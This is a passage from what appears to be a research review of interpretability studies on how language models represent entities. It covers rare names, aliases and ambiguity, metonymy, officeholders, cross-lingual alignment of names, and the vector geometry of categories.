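| Name with mother's name | 15 | 0 |

A model will probably recall a president's country and party. The president's fame helps little with the name of the president's mother, because the two names appear together in the training data about as often as a deputy minister's name appears with the deputy's party. If BLOOM's results are a rough guide, the model has perhaps a one in four chance of getting each of these two facts, the mother's name and the deputy's party, right.

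Suppose someone fits an LRE for "politician's country" to this president and 99 equally obscure deputy ministers. The average co-occurrence count is (150,000 + 99 × 200) / 100 = 1,698. This is above the threshold for OLMo-7B, although 99 of the 100 pairs co-occur only 200 times each. The average is therefore a poor guide to whether the map will work for a particular deputy.

With an eightfold error, the estimated number of mentions could be anywhere from about 40 to 2,500 for the deputy and from about 50,000 to 3.3 million for the president. The method could distinguish the deputy from the president, but not from a minister with 1,500 mentions. It would also require a relation whose answers are the politicians' names, as in "The deputy minister of fisheries is".

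A model is probably also more likely to repeat a false statement from its prompt about the deputy's party than one about the president's. Gottesman and colleagues gave their model prompts such as "The capital of France is Rome. The capital of France is" and checked whether it continued with "Rome". It repeated the false answer more often when the subject and the true answer rarely appeared together in the training data.

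### Traits borrowed from similar names

For rare entities, the hidden state often seems to indicate what kind of name the model has read without identifying whose it is. When Morand and colleagues decoded names from the state on their last token, success depended more on how often a name occurred in a large public training collection than on its number of tokens. Phi-2's failures included these:

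| Name in the text | Decoded name |
| --- | --- |
| Wenchang | Changsha |
| Kim Pan Keun | Lee Dong-kook |
| Ole Einar Bjorndalen | Bjorn Dæhlie |
| Guenther Huber | Peter Huber |
| Patasse | Passeau |

Wenchang and Changsha are both Chinese cities, Kim and Lee are both South Korean footballers, and Bjørndalen and Dæhlie are both Norwegian skiers. The model's internal state retained the country, and perhaps the athletes' sport, but not the specific city or person. "Patasse" is presumably Ange-Félix Patassé, a former president of the Central African Republic, so high office doesn't guarantee a well-separated representation.

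In some of the less serious failures, the model wrote "Yangon", the city's current name, for "Rangoon", and "John Major" for "Major". Morand and colleagues also measured which name the model wrote, not how far apart its internal states are, so their results are only indirect evidence that the states for rare entities are closer together.

Morand and colleagues could train a vector the size of the hidden state to make Phi-2 write almost any name, so lack of room there does not explain the failures. Storing the full name in one state may be largely unnecessary, because attention can retrieve the spelling from earlier tokens.

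A model's correct answer about an obscure entity may be a guess. Mallen and colleagues found that models could often name the country of an obscure entity, and that their accuracy on this question hardly depended on the entity's popularity. They suggest that models use clues in the names. For relations with few possible answers, models also tended to give the most common one, such as "red" for a color. Accuracy was lower for occupations and film directors, which are harder to guess, and it rose with popularity in the larger models.

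### Whether more text or a larger model helps

Adding more general web text is an inefficient way to improve a model's knowledge of rare entities. Kandpal and colleagues found that using about five times as much text usually brings only small gains. Facts that are rare in one text collection also tend to be rare in others. The researchers ranked trivia questions by their number of relevant documents in each of five collections, and the correlations between the rankings were 0.87 to 0.97. Text about the particular entity should help more, but the retraining experiment tested only the effect of deleting documents.

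Early results suggested that increasing model size does little to improve recall of rare facts. On the 4,000 least popular questions in Mallen and colleagues' collection, accuracy rose only from about 15% in a model with six billion weights to 19% in GPT-3. Kandpal and colleagues extrapolated from BLOOM that a model might need a quadrillion weights to answer questions about rare facts competitively.

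That forecast now looks too pessimistic for facts on Wikipedia. Calderon and colleagues found that a Gemma 3 model from Google with one billion weights had failed to encode 85% of the facts tested, compared with 23% for the version with 27 billion. But many of the larger model's errors were on facts it had encoded but could not recall, so size improved storage more than retrieval.

Many entities not covered by Wikipedia are still too rare for even the largest models to recall reliably. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested 201 models on 1,311 questions at seven levels of obscurity. For computer scientists with 10 to 50 citations, even a model with 1.6 trillion weights could not reliably give both their field and one verifiable detail, such as a paper or a co-author. Across 93 open models, accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of weights. Newer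 models did not do significantly better than older ones of the same size.

Li dropped questions that a weaker reference model got right and a stronger one got wrong, which makes the effect of model size look somewhat neater than it is. Still, both studies are consistent with larger models storing facts about rarer entities, though not the rarest.

Neither Li nor Calderon and colleagues examined hidden states, so their results don't show whether larger models also separate rare entities more clearly. Morand and colleagues' decoding test offers some evidence that they do, because larger models generally reproduced more names from the last token. The largest model in that test had about seven billion weights.

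## Do different names for one entity lead to the same representation?

A model's training text usually refers to an entity by several names. Barack Obama, for example, may also appear as "President Obama" or "the 44th US president". One name can also refer to more than one entity, as "Obama" can mean Barack or Michelle Obama. *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (Sakata, Heinzerling et al., 2025) calls the first problem *variability* and the second *ambiguity*. If a researcher measures a model's representation of an entity using only one name, the result may not hold for the entity's other names and may partly reflect a different entity.

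They measure the ambiguity of a name by its entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the name's occurrences that refer to entity i. In the data, "Ohio" refers to the state 198 times and the river 12 times, so its entropy is about 0.2 (using natural logarithms). "Oxford" can refer to the city, the university, a town in Mississippi or a parliamentary constituency, and its entropy is about 1.2.

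The variability of an entity's names is measured as the number of single-character edits needed to turn one name into another, divided by the length of the longer name and averaged over all pairs of names. "Emmy" and "Emmys" differ by one edit in five characters, or 0.2. "EU" and "European Union" differ by 12 edits in 14 characters, or 0.86.

### Do mentions of one entity cluster?

Sakata and colleagues tested five models on about 160,000 sentences mentioning some 7,900 entities.

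1. They gave the model each sentence twice in a row and recorded the state at the last name token in the second copy, where it can reflect the whole sentence.
2. They reduced each state to 20 numbers with linear discriminant analysis, which finds the directions that best separate labelled groups, in this case the entities.
3. They averaged the states for each entity and assigned every mention to the entity with the nearest average.

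Suppose the data contain ten mentions of Barack Obama and five of Michelle Obama, and eight of his mentions and one of hers are nearest to his average representation. These nine mentions form his cluster. Its *purity*, the share of its mentions that belong to its most common entity, is 8/9. Its *inverse purity*, the share of all his mentions that it contains, is 8/10. The harmonic mean of the two, called F1, is 0.84.

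The table shows the area under the curve of F1 across difficulty levels, which is roughly the average F1 over easy and hard cases. For each model, the first two columns give the best layer.

| | Ambiguity | Variability | Variability, final layer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
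| Mistral 7B | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| Word vectors that ignore context | 0.35 | 0.61 | – |
| A new random vector for every mention | 0.67 | 0.00 | – |

In the four larger models tested, different names for the same entity cluster best between layers 4 and 7, then become less tightly clustered. Sakata and colleagues suggest that later layers prepare the next word, which interferes with the representation of the entity's identity. A comparison of two names for one politician could therefore find a close match in an early layer and a poor one near the output. Different entities that share a name, however, stay about equally well separated up to the final layer once they have separated. In Llama 2 7B, for example, mentions of Georgia the country and Georgia the US state are mixed together at the input and clearly separate by layer 8.

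Very dissimilar names remain a problem at every depth. All the models did notably worse when name variability exceeded 0.8. For example, Llama 2 7B scored only 0.5 on the Spanish basketball club Saski Baskonia, which also appears as "Taugrés".

### How far to trust the clusters

Using all 4,096 numbers in each state, random vectors scored 0.99, better than any model, because each entity's average includes the mention being assigned. The researchers therefore reduced the states to 20 numbers. Random vectors then scored 0.01 on the full data but still scored 0.67 on ambiguous names, presumably because each name could refer to only a few entities. So the models' advantage on ambiguous names is smaller than the comparison with word vectors suggests.

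The reduction uses the correct entity labels, and the paper describes no held-out mentions for that step, so some of the separation could come from fitting directions to these particular mentions. The random vectors don't control for this, because the researchers generated them directly with 20 numbers, without the reduction. An untrained model put through the same procedure would be a better control. Overfitting probably isn't the whole explanation, though, because it should help late layers as much as early ones, and the variability scores fall sharply in late layers.

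Differences in topic could also produce clusters. Sentences about Georgia the country tend to mention Tbilisi or Russia, and sentences about the US state tend to mention Atlanta. A model that only recorded the topic of the text would separate the two quite well without representing either as an entity.

In a further test, Sakata and colleagues copied the state of a mention into the position of X in the question "Does X refer to A or B?" The wrong option was the entity with the most similar state, such as San Francisco for San Diego. Llama 2 13B chose correctly about 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so it can use the state to tell similar entities apart. But the right option is often spelled the same as the mention, so the test provides little evidence about whether the model recognizes an entity under another name.

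### Facts that depend on the name

If two names led to the same representation, the model should give the same answers for both. Sakata and colleagues had Llama 2 7B complete sentences such as "[X] was founded in" using different names for each of 40 organizations. When an organization's names were similar to each other, the most common answer made up 71% of the answers on average, compared with 39% when they were dissimilar. Inconsistent answers could still be close, as when the model dated the founding of the "Holy Cross Brothers" to 1847 and that of the "Brothers of Holy Cross" to 1845. However, the two groups contain different organizations, so the gap may arise because those with dissimilar names are more obscure.

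Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026) avoid that problem in *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* by asking for the same fact about the same entity under different names. They took the names from Wikipedia redirects, which send a reader who looks up "NYT" to the article on *The New York Times*. They collected 15,888 pairs of an article title and an alternative name. Pythia-12B correctly said that David Guetta was a DJ, but said that "Jack Back", one of his pseudonyms, was an actor. Sometimes the alternative name works better. The same model said that José García Castro played baseball, but correctly answered soccer when he was called "Pepillo II".

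Nishida and colleagues tested 13 models, including GPT-4o mini and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and all of them changed some answers when only the name changed. Aliases and abbreviations had the largest effect, with initials such as "NYT" especially unreliable, while differences in accents, punctuation or capitals had the smallest. This fits the clustering results, though the researchers did not examine hidden states.

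They also asked whether models learn facts separately for each name. If so, only the frequency of the name in the question should matter. In models with public training text, accuracy on an alternative name was related both to that name's frequency and to the entity's total frequency under all its names. With the other frequency held constant, the correlations with accuracy for Pythia-12B were 0.06 for the name and 0.15 for the entity. For the largest OLMo 2 model, they were 0.11 and 0.07. These correlations are weak, but they suggest that an entity's names share some of what the model has learned. The entity cells that respond to several spellings suggest the same.

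### An identity or a spelling?

A model's internal states for "Obama" and "Barack Obama" might be similar because both names refer to the same man, or because both contain "Obama". The name-decoding experiment by Morand and colleagues helps to separate these explanations. For each layer, they trained a *task vector* that prompts the model to write out a name from the state of the name's last token. They left the model's weights unchanged. Each vector has to work for every name, so it can't contain the names itself.

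The best models' 65% success rate partly reflects spelling. Phi-2's success rate was already 33% using the last token's initial vector, before any layer had combined it with the rest of the name. So the last token and the model's knowledge of which names end with it are enough for about half of the success.

Averaging the initial vectors of all the tokens in a name raised Phi-2's rate to 51%, but the average loses the tokens' order, and the model wrote "YALIT" for "ITALY". States from the middle layers reached 64% even though they came from the last token alone, so they must contain more than a list of the name's tokens.

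Another result suggests that a name's spelling and facts about the entity are partly separate within the state. Averaging the states of a name's tokens within a layer, or passing them through a trained linear map, made it easier to reproduce the name but harder to recover a landmark's country. A representation chosen because it reproduces names well may therefore be poor for studying what the model knows about the entity.

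The 65% figure understates how often the hidden state identifies the entity, because only the original spelling counts as correct. Writing "New York City" for "NYC" is scored as a failure, as was "Yangon" for "Rangoon" earlier. Such errors are better evidence that the hidden state encodes the entity than an exact copy would be.

Morand and colleagues also conclude that models can handle names that were not in their training data. This conclusion mainly applies when the model can copy the spelling from the original sentence, so the state only has to mark a place in the text. The model still has to recognize where the name begins. Phi-2 copied names correctly 93% of the time, but random sequences of three tokens at most 19% of the time. Success on an unseen name therefore shows that the model treats the name as a unit, but not that it has stored an identity for the entity named.

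### When a place stands for a government

Like "Georgia", "Washington" is ambiguous and can mean a city, a state or the first US president. But in "Washington said that it would impose sanctions", it means the US government. Linguists call this *metonymy*, using the name of one thing for something closely connected with it. Similarly, "the Kremlin" can mean a fortress in Moscow or the Russian government, and "the White House" can mean a building or the president's administration.

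Most experiments on metonymic names used BERT, a 2018 Google model that reads a whole sentence at once instead of predicting it from left to right. The 2024 survey *Computational Approaches to the Detection of Lesser-Known Rhetorical Figures* notes that such work often covers only locations or organizations. In *Target Word Masking for Location Metonymy Resolution* (2020), Li, Vasardani and colleagues trained a BERT classifier that achieved the best results at the time on five collections of place names.

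The surrounding words can matter more than the name itself. *Impact of Target Word and Context on End-to-End Metonymy Detection* (2021) gives the example of a man who "graduated from Compostela", meaning the university. A BERT classifier given the name got this wrong, while versions given the sentence with the name masked got it right. Apparently, a classifier can rely too much on the usual meaning of a familiar place name. These experiments show that a model can be trained to label metonymy, but they don't show how it represents "the Kremlin" in ordinary use.

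No published experiment appears to compare the two senses of such names inside a current left-to-right model. Sakata and colleagues come closest, because their data include "Oxford" as both a city and a university, but they don't report such cases separately.

Studies of ordinary ambiguous words offer some guidance. *ICA Lens* (2026) found that the word "bank" starts with the same vector in every sentence, and that later layers add components for finance and companies when the preceding words concern money. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (2026) examined GPT-2 Small, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5-32B. The senses of a word were most distinct in the middle layers and partly converged again later, although the models' predictions differed. This is compatible with the lasting separation that Sakata and colleagues found, because they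 looked only at directions chosen to separate entities, while the later study compared whole hidden states.

*Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) found that fewer than 1% of MLP neurons in any layer of GPT-2 and two BERT-like models responded selectively to one sense of a word. A classifier using these neurons identified the sense more than 90% of the time, while one using neurons insensitive to sense did little better than chance.

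The two senses of "Washington" are probably harder to separate than those of "bank", because a capital and its government have much in common. *To Word Senses and Beyond* (2024) cites a review by Haber and Poesio, who report that models can detect multiple senses of a word but that the representations of those senses may overlap.

The position of the name also affects what an experimenter can measure. If a text begins "Washington said that", a left-to-right model processes the name before the verb that reveals its sense, so it can only resolve the sense at later tokens. An experimenter who measures only the last name token would find the same state as in "Washington lies on the Potomac" and could wrongly conclude that the model doesn't distinguish the city from the government. Repeating the text, as Sakata and colleagues did, avoids this problem, but the model may process the second copy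 differently from a text it reads once.

### Descriptions that stand for a name

"The 44th US president" contains no part of Obama's name, so the model has to infer the person from the description. It can do this internally. In Claude 3 Sonnet, for example, some country features were active on descriptions of the country as well as on its name.

Morand and colleagues used a method called the *Entity Lens* to look for names that the text doesn't state. It applies their task vectors to the state on any token. In the text that linked "City of Lights" to Paris, Phi-2's final-layer state on the later word "landmark" decoded as "Eiffel Tower". This is one chosen example, and the method produces a name even when no entity is present. It decoded the initial vector of "The" as "U.S. News & World Report".

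Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Before the Word*, compared descriptions and names more systematically, using 200 concrete nouns rather than people or offices. Each of three small models read a description that did not contain the name, followed by "This object is called". Cárdenas Piepereit then ranked the actual name and ten other names by how close their states were to the state on "called". The score is the average of one divided by the right name's rank, so it is 1 if the right name is always closest and about 0.27 by chance.

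| Model | Halfway through the layers | Three quarters of the way |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.36 | 0.68 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 0.39 | 0.82 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.42 | 0.90 |

Copying the state on "called" into a prompt without the description gave a similar result. Halfway through the layers, the copied state made the right name no more likely than a state from the description of a closely related object did. Three quarters of the way through, it made the right name about twice as likely as the related object's state did in the two smaller models, and about 70 times as likely in Phi-3-mini. However, a second method for reading names out of the state stayed near chance. The study needs independent replication because AI agents wrote the descriptions and code, ran the experiments and drafted the paper.

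Descriptions therefore seem to lead to a state similar to the name's, but only in fairly late layers, when the model is about to write the name. The names that Sakata and colleagues studied clustered best about a fifth of the way through the layers. If the same holds for people, "the 44th US president" and "Obama" would have different states in an early layer, even in a model that can identify them as the same man.

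A late match can also make facts harder to recall. To complete "The wife of the 44th US president is", a model must first identify Obama and then recall his wife. Biran and colleagues (2024), cited by Cárdenas Piepereit, found that on such questions models identify the unstated entity in early layers but take the second step late. Copying a state from a later layer back into an earlier one corrected up to 66% of the wrong answers, presumably because the model then had enough layers left for the second step.

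### When an office changes hands

A numbered description always refers to the same person, although one person can have two. Donald Trump is both "the 45th US president" and "the 47th US president". Who "the US president" refers to depends on the date. It meant Obama in a news article from 2015, Trump in one from 2018 and Biden in one from 2022. A model trained on all three articles has learned to continue the same phrase with facts about three different men.

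No published study seems to have tracked how a model's internal representation of an office changes with its holder. The date should matter, since dates in a prompt can affect what a model recalls. Without a date, the representation might mainly reflect the holder most common in the training text, a mix of several holders, or the office itself.

A model should not represent an office and the person who holds it identically. The presidency dates from 1789, while Obama was born in 1961 and was not yet president in a sentence about him in 2004. Sakata and colleagues also question whether perfect clustering by entity would be desirable, since a model may benefit from some overlap between entities of the same kind. To study an officeholder, a researcher would have to test the name without the office, the office without the name, and the same office with an earlier holder. Without these comparisons,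 the researcher could not tell whether an unusual response to "President Trump" was due to the man, the presidency or the combination.

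## Is an entity the same inside the model in every language?

A model can answer a question about a country correctly in English and get the same question wrong in Japanese. The Japanese name may lead to a different representation of the country, or it may lead to the same one and the error may arise later in the model's processing. Anyone who studies entities through their English names needs to know which explanation is right, because a finding about "Canada" is much more likely to hold for "カナダ" if both names lead to the same representation.

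### Three points of failure

In the usual account, early layers map the name into a space shared between languages, middle layers retrieve the fact there, and the last layers put the answer into the language of the question. If a model correctly completes "The capital of Canada is" but gets the Japanese version, "カナダの首都は", wrong, the error may come from any of these stages. The early layers may fail to map "カナダ" into the shared space, the middle layers may fail to retrieve the capital, or the last layers may fail to put the answer into Japanese.

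| What fails | Inside the model | How to detect it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mapping the name | The state on "カナダ" has little in common with the state on "Canada" | The model mistranslates "カナダ", and writing "Canada" in the Japanese question helps |
| Retrieving the fact | The name's state is fine, but "Ottawa" never becomes prominent in the middle layers | The model translates "カナダ" correctly, and the English name doesn't help |
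| Producing the answer | "Ottawa" is prominent in the middle layers, but the model writes "トロント" (Toronto) | Reading the middle layers gives the right answer in English |

If the model simply doesn't know the capital, it fails in English too.

### Late failures

Wang, Adel and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Multilinguality*, found a real case of the last kind. They used the *logit lens*, which applies the model's output layer to an earlier hidden state to see which tokens that state favors. When they asked Llama 2 7B in Chinese for Canada's capital, "Ottawa" was the leading candidate in the middle layers, but the model answered "Toronto" in Chinese.

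Across 12 languages, the right answer in Llama 2 began to grow stronger at about layer 12 of 32, both in English and in the language of the question. After layer 28, the English word weakened while the word in the question's language kept growing stronger. About 90% of Llama 2's training text was English, and English words dominated its upper-middle layers whatever the language of the question. In a small version of BLOOM, whose training text was 31% English, the strongest words in those layers came from a mix of English, French, Spanish and other languages in Latin script, so the shared space need not be English.

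Hidden states for the same question in two languages also became very similar in the middle layers, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (identical directions score 1). But until about layer 12 in Llama 2, a question about Canada's capital was nearly as similar to a question about Spain's capital in another language as it was to its own translation. The states mostly shared the relation up to that point, and they came to share the answer as well only in later layers. Wang and colleagues took all these measurements at the end of the prompt, so they describe the answer rather than the state on the country's name.

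Retrieval failures were more common in *Paths Not Taken* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which studied Llama 3.2 3B using 477 facts written in six languages and examined the Japanese prompts in detail. The model answered only 21.3% of the Japanese prompts correctly. In 21.7% of the errors, the correct English answer ranked first in the middle layers but the Japanese one never did. In the other 78.3%, even the English answer didn't emerge. Some of those errors may involve facts that the model can't recall in English either.

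Lu and colleagues repaired both kinds of error by adding a vector to the hidden state on the final token. For the first kind, they subtracted the average state on factual prompts from the average on translation prompts and added the difference at layer 21. When the model had the right English answer internally, it now gave the right final answer 68% of the time, up from 40%. For the second kind, they averaged states from prompts that began with five solved examples and added the result at layer 3. Together, the two vectors raised accuracy by 19 percentage points on average. Each vector is an average over many relations and languages, so neither contains a particular fact. The model must therefore have stored many of the facts it had failed to give.

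The 78.3% figure probably overstates how often retrieval fails in general, because Lu and colleagues gave the model no examples of the task. They found that five examples helped more than their vectors did, so some of the failures may come from the model not recognizing what the prompt asks for, rather than from how it handles an entity such as Canada.

A model can also fail to recall a fact in a language even when its training text includes the fact in that language. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) tested facts that Wikipedia covers in every language in the test, and prompting models to work through other languages still improved recall.

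### Does the name reach the shared space?

Lu and colleagues left the first stage largely unexplored, partly because the logit lens is unreliable in early layers. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied it through models' behavior in *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency*. They tested 12 Llama, Qwen, Gemma and OLMo models of 1 to 13 billion weights on 2,619 facts in 17 languages, and compared two scores for each of the 136 language pairs.

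- *Alignment* is how often the model correctly translates an entity's name, averaged over both directions. Liu and colleagues measured it separately for subjects (Canada) and objects (Ottawa).
- *Consistency* is the number of facts the model gets right in both languages, divided by the number it gets right in at least one. If it gets 80 facts right in English, 50 in Japanese and 45 in both, consistency is 45/85, or 0.53.

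In every model, consistency correlated above 0.7 with subject alignment and above 0.5 with object alignment. This fits the idea that a model must recognize an entity before it can recall the same fact about it. But a model trained on little text in a language will tend to be bad at both translation and recall in that language, which could produce such a correlation by itself. For objects, the two tests also overlap directly, since the model has to write "オタワ" (Ottawa) to pass either one.

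Translation accuracy is also only indirect, behavioral evidence of a shared representation. A model might have learned that "カナダ" and "Canada" are translations without using similar internal states for them in other contexts. It might also represent the country well but fail to spell its name.

Liu and colleagues called an individual fact aligned if the model managed at least one of four translations, of the subject or the object in either direction. Fewer than 10% of unaligned facts were consistent in any model, so recognizing the name seems close to necessary for consistency. In the Gemma and Qwen models, over 99% of consistent facts were also aligned, but this is weaker evidence because the standard is lenient. Gemma 3 12B aligned over 99% of all facts by that standard and got only 64% right in both languages. When large multilingual models are inconsistent, failure to recognize the name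 is rarely the reason.

An experiment by Liu and colleagues supports this reading. They added the English name in brackets to each question, as in "カナダ (Canada)", and left the rest in the original language.

| Model | Accuracy, original | With English name | Consistency, original | With English name |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
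| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.55 |

OLMo 2, which learned mainly from English, gained the most from having the English name added to the original, and gains were especially large for languages in non-Latin scripts. In Gemma 3 12B, adding the English name removed only about a ninth of the errors. Replacing the original name with the English one helped somewhat less than adding it, and in the smallest OLMo model, replacement lowered consistency from 0.27 to 0.24.

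Using the logit lens, Liu and colleagues found that the right answer ranked higher in the later layers when the prompt contained the English name, both in the language of the question and in six comparison languages. They take this as evidence that the entities are better aligned across languages. But it is direct evidence only about the answer, because they didn't compare the models' hidden states for "カナダ" and "Canada".

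### How much comes from English text

If an entity's names in different languages led to exactly the same representation, a model could learn a fact about it from English text and use that fact in every language. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, tested how far this happens. They checked 1,197 facts in 12 languages as OLMo-7B, a mainly English model, trained from its first steps to about 1.7 trillion tokens.

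For each language, they counted the training documents that contain both the subject and the object as that language writes them. Across all languages, the logarithm of this count had a correlation of 0.93 with the probability of correct recall. Individual facts were less predictable. The researchers chose the threshold for each language that best separated the facts the model recalled from those it didn't, with these results:

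| Language | Threshold (documents) | Facts on the correct side | Recalled despite a lower count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 108 | 82% | 7 |
| Russian | 370 | 72% | 330 |
| Chinese | 502 | 75% | 296 |
| Catalan | 2,506 | 63% | 384 |
| Arabic | 3,485 | 83% | 209 |

The last column contains the evidence for transfer from English. Facts that the model recalled despite a low count mostly belonged to relations with few possible answers, usually named entities, such as a country's continent. Languages in Latin script benefited across more relations, including citizenship, probably because names in those languages often resemble the English ones, as Catalan "Bulgària" does.

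These numbers overstate the transfer. A Catalan fact found in 2,000 documents counts as low-frequency here, although the model could easily have learned it from Catalan text. Relations with few possible answers are also the easiest to guess. Liu and colleagues found that when the model recalled a rare fact, the prompt's internal state was more similar to that of its English version than when the model missed one. This supports transfer, but they measured similarity at the final token, where the state already reflects the answer, so the similarity could result from correct recall rather than cause it. They did not train models on altered text, which would be needed to settle the matter.

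Transfer between languages is limited. OLMo-7B reached about 80% accuracy in English after only 209 billion tokens, but its accuracy in most other languages was still much lower when training ended. Arabic, Japanese and Korean stopped improving very early. Script mattered more than language family, since Turkish, which uses Latin script, kept improving, while Greek, which is more closely related to English but has its own alphabet, did not.

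### Shared features and language-specific ones

The best evidence that names in different languages share something comes from inside the models. The entity cell for Paris responds to the name in different scripts, as does the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet. *When Meanings Meet* (2026) describes how to use patching as a causal test for ordinary words. Researchers average the model's internal states for "mill" over translation prompts in several pairs of languages, then insert the average while the model is translating "skirt" into French. If the model writes the French for "mill", the averaged state works independently of the source languages and the model can express it in French.

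*Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) used patching on facts such as capitals to compare separate models, one trained on English and the others on French, German, Spanish, Japanese or Chinese. It used news text to fit a rotation from the English model's states to those of each other model. Inserting the rotated English state for one country while the other model read about a second country shifted the prediction towards the first country's capital in 85% of cases in one comparison. A state from the same model did so in 98% of cases, and a random vector in about 50%. Models trained on different languages can thus arrange countries in similar ways, though matching them up takes a fitted rotation.

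Lindsey and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "The opposite of 'small' is" in English, French and Chinese. When they replaced the features for "small" at that word with features for "hot" from an English prompt, the model gave the opposite of "hot" in each language. Swapping a separate group of early features could also change the language of the answer. English still had a special role, in that the shared features for "large" often had stronger direct effects on the English word than on its translations.

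To see how widely models share features across languages, researchers recorded every feature active anywhere in a paragraph and in its translation, then divided the number active in both by the number active in at least one. If 60 features are active in both and 200 in at least one, the overlap is 0.3. They used unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages as a baseline. Overlap was low in the first and last layers and highest in the middle. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku shares more than twice the proportion of its features between languages as a smaller model does. The increase was most notable between languages with different scripts.

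In preliminary results published in *Circuits Updates*, Jermyn and Gurnee (2025) found that a text and its translation share more features as the text gets longer. Between English and French, the last sentences of a paragraph and its translation shared more features than the first sentences did. Jermyn and Gurnee think the model builds up a fuller representation as it processes more text. A name on its own may therefore share far fewer features across languages than the same name late in an article.

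Other features respond mainly to one language. *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Deng, Wan and colleagues, 2025) looked for them in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B by scoring each feature on its average activation in the target language minus its average in the other languages. For example, a feature that averages 6 on Spanish text and 0.5 elsewhere scores 5.5. Ablating a language's top two features made the model much worse at predicting text in that language and affected other languages far less. With a stricter filter, *LangFIR* (2026) typically found fewer than five such features per language in Llama 3.1 8B, with the fewest for English.

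Shared and language-specific features can be active on the same token, so the two sets of findings don't conflict. A state on "カナダ" could contain a feature for Canada and another for Japanese text. The second also depends on the surrounding text. When Deng and colleagues put a Korean noun at the end of a Spanish sentence, the Spanish feature became more active on the noun and the Korean feature less so. They used only five sentences per language and no names, but the state on "Siemens" probably also differs between a German article and an English one, even though the spelling is the same.

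### Testing a property found with English names

Suppose a probe finds something unusual about Canada among other countries, using English names only. The finding might concern the country, the word "Canada" or the way English texts write about Canada. To separate these, a researcher could vary the language of the name and the language of the sentence independently:

| | English name | Japanese name |
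| --- | --- | --- |
| English sentence | "Canada" in English | "カナダ" in English |
| Japanese sentence | "Canada" in Japanese | "カナダ" in Japanese |

A property found in all four cases probably belongs to the representation of the country. A property found only in the left column depends on the English name, and one found only in the top row depends on English context. Brzezinka's familiarity probes mostly carried over from Polish to English questions about the same names, but they covered only half of this design.

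A property that disappears in Japanese is harder to interpret. The model may not have mapped the name properly, it may have learned too little about the entity from Japanese text, or the measuring tool may be at fault. *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) argues that SAEs trained only on English text represent other languages' features weakly or lose them altogether. It is therefore essential to compare other countries in the same four conditions, because if the probe's scores shrink for all of them in Japanese, the loss is not evidence of anything particular to Canada.

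An English-only search can also miss a property altogether. A provincial official in China may appear in thousands of Chinese documents and hardly any English ones, and results from OLMo-7B suggest that most of what a model knows about such a person depends on the Chinese text. The search should use the person's name in Chinese script. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) cites a finding that writing a language in Latin letters instead of its own script activates a largely different set of language-associated features, so a search with a transliterated name could still miss the property.

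## How are people tied to parties, firms to parent companies and states to alliances?

Comparing Canada with other countries assumes that a model treats countries as a group. But an entity can belong to a group in different ways:

- *Kind:* a senator is a politician, and Siemens is a company.
- *Part:* a subsidiary is part of a corporate group, and Bavaria is part of Germany.
- *Membership:* a politician is in a party, and France is in NATO.

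Most research on how models represent groups concerns kinds, such as senators as a kind of politician, so its results may not hold for parts, such as a company's subsidiaries, or members, such as the states in an alliance. Whatever is true of all politicians is true of every senator, but a subsidiary can have a different chief executive and headquarters from its parent company. Membership doesn't extend to a member's parts. For example, Marseille is part of France, which is in NATO, but Marseille is not a NATO member. Memberships also overlap (Ireland is in the European Union but not NATO, and Norway is in NATO but not the Union), and they can end.

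### A category as a vector

*The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) presents the most developed theory of kinds. It covers only the last step of a model's computation, in which the model scores each token in its vocabulary by taking the dot product of the final hidden state and that token's output vector γ.

Park and colleagues first rescale the output vectors:

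g = Cov(γ)^(−1/2) (γ − γ₀)

Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of all the output vectors, and γ₀ is a chosen origin. This rescaling, called *whitening*, gives the vectors equal variance in every direction. An opposite rescaling of the hidden state keeps the model's predictions the same. The inner product of two output vectors u and v, measured from the origin, is then

⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ v

Suppose the output vectors have a variance of 4 along the first axis and 1 along the second, with no covariance. For u = (2, 1) and v = (2, −1), the ordinary dot product is 4 − 1 = 3. The new inner product is 4/4 − 1/1 = 0, so the vectors are perpendicular. Whether two concepts are perpendicular therefore depends on the choice of inner product. Park and colleagues chose one that makes concepts perpendicular if each can vary independently of the other, such as the language of a word and the sex of the person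 it describes.

In their definition, a vector represents the category "animal" if adding it to the hidden state makes animal words more likely without changing the relative odds of a mammal and a bird, or of any unrelated property. They prove that such a vector must have the same dot product with every animal word, so "cat" and "dog" score equally as animals, and, for a suitable origin, a dot product of zero with every other word. This fixes the vector's length, so one can add and subtract category vectors.

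The vector for a subcategory is the vector for its parent category plus a perpendicular component. The vectors for sibling categories form the corners of a *simplex*, which is a triangle for three categories and a tetrahedron for four. Park and colleagues prove this assuming that, for any given set of probabilities for the siblings, some context can produce it.

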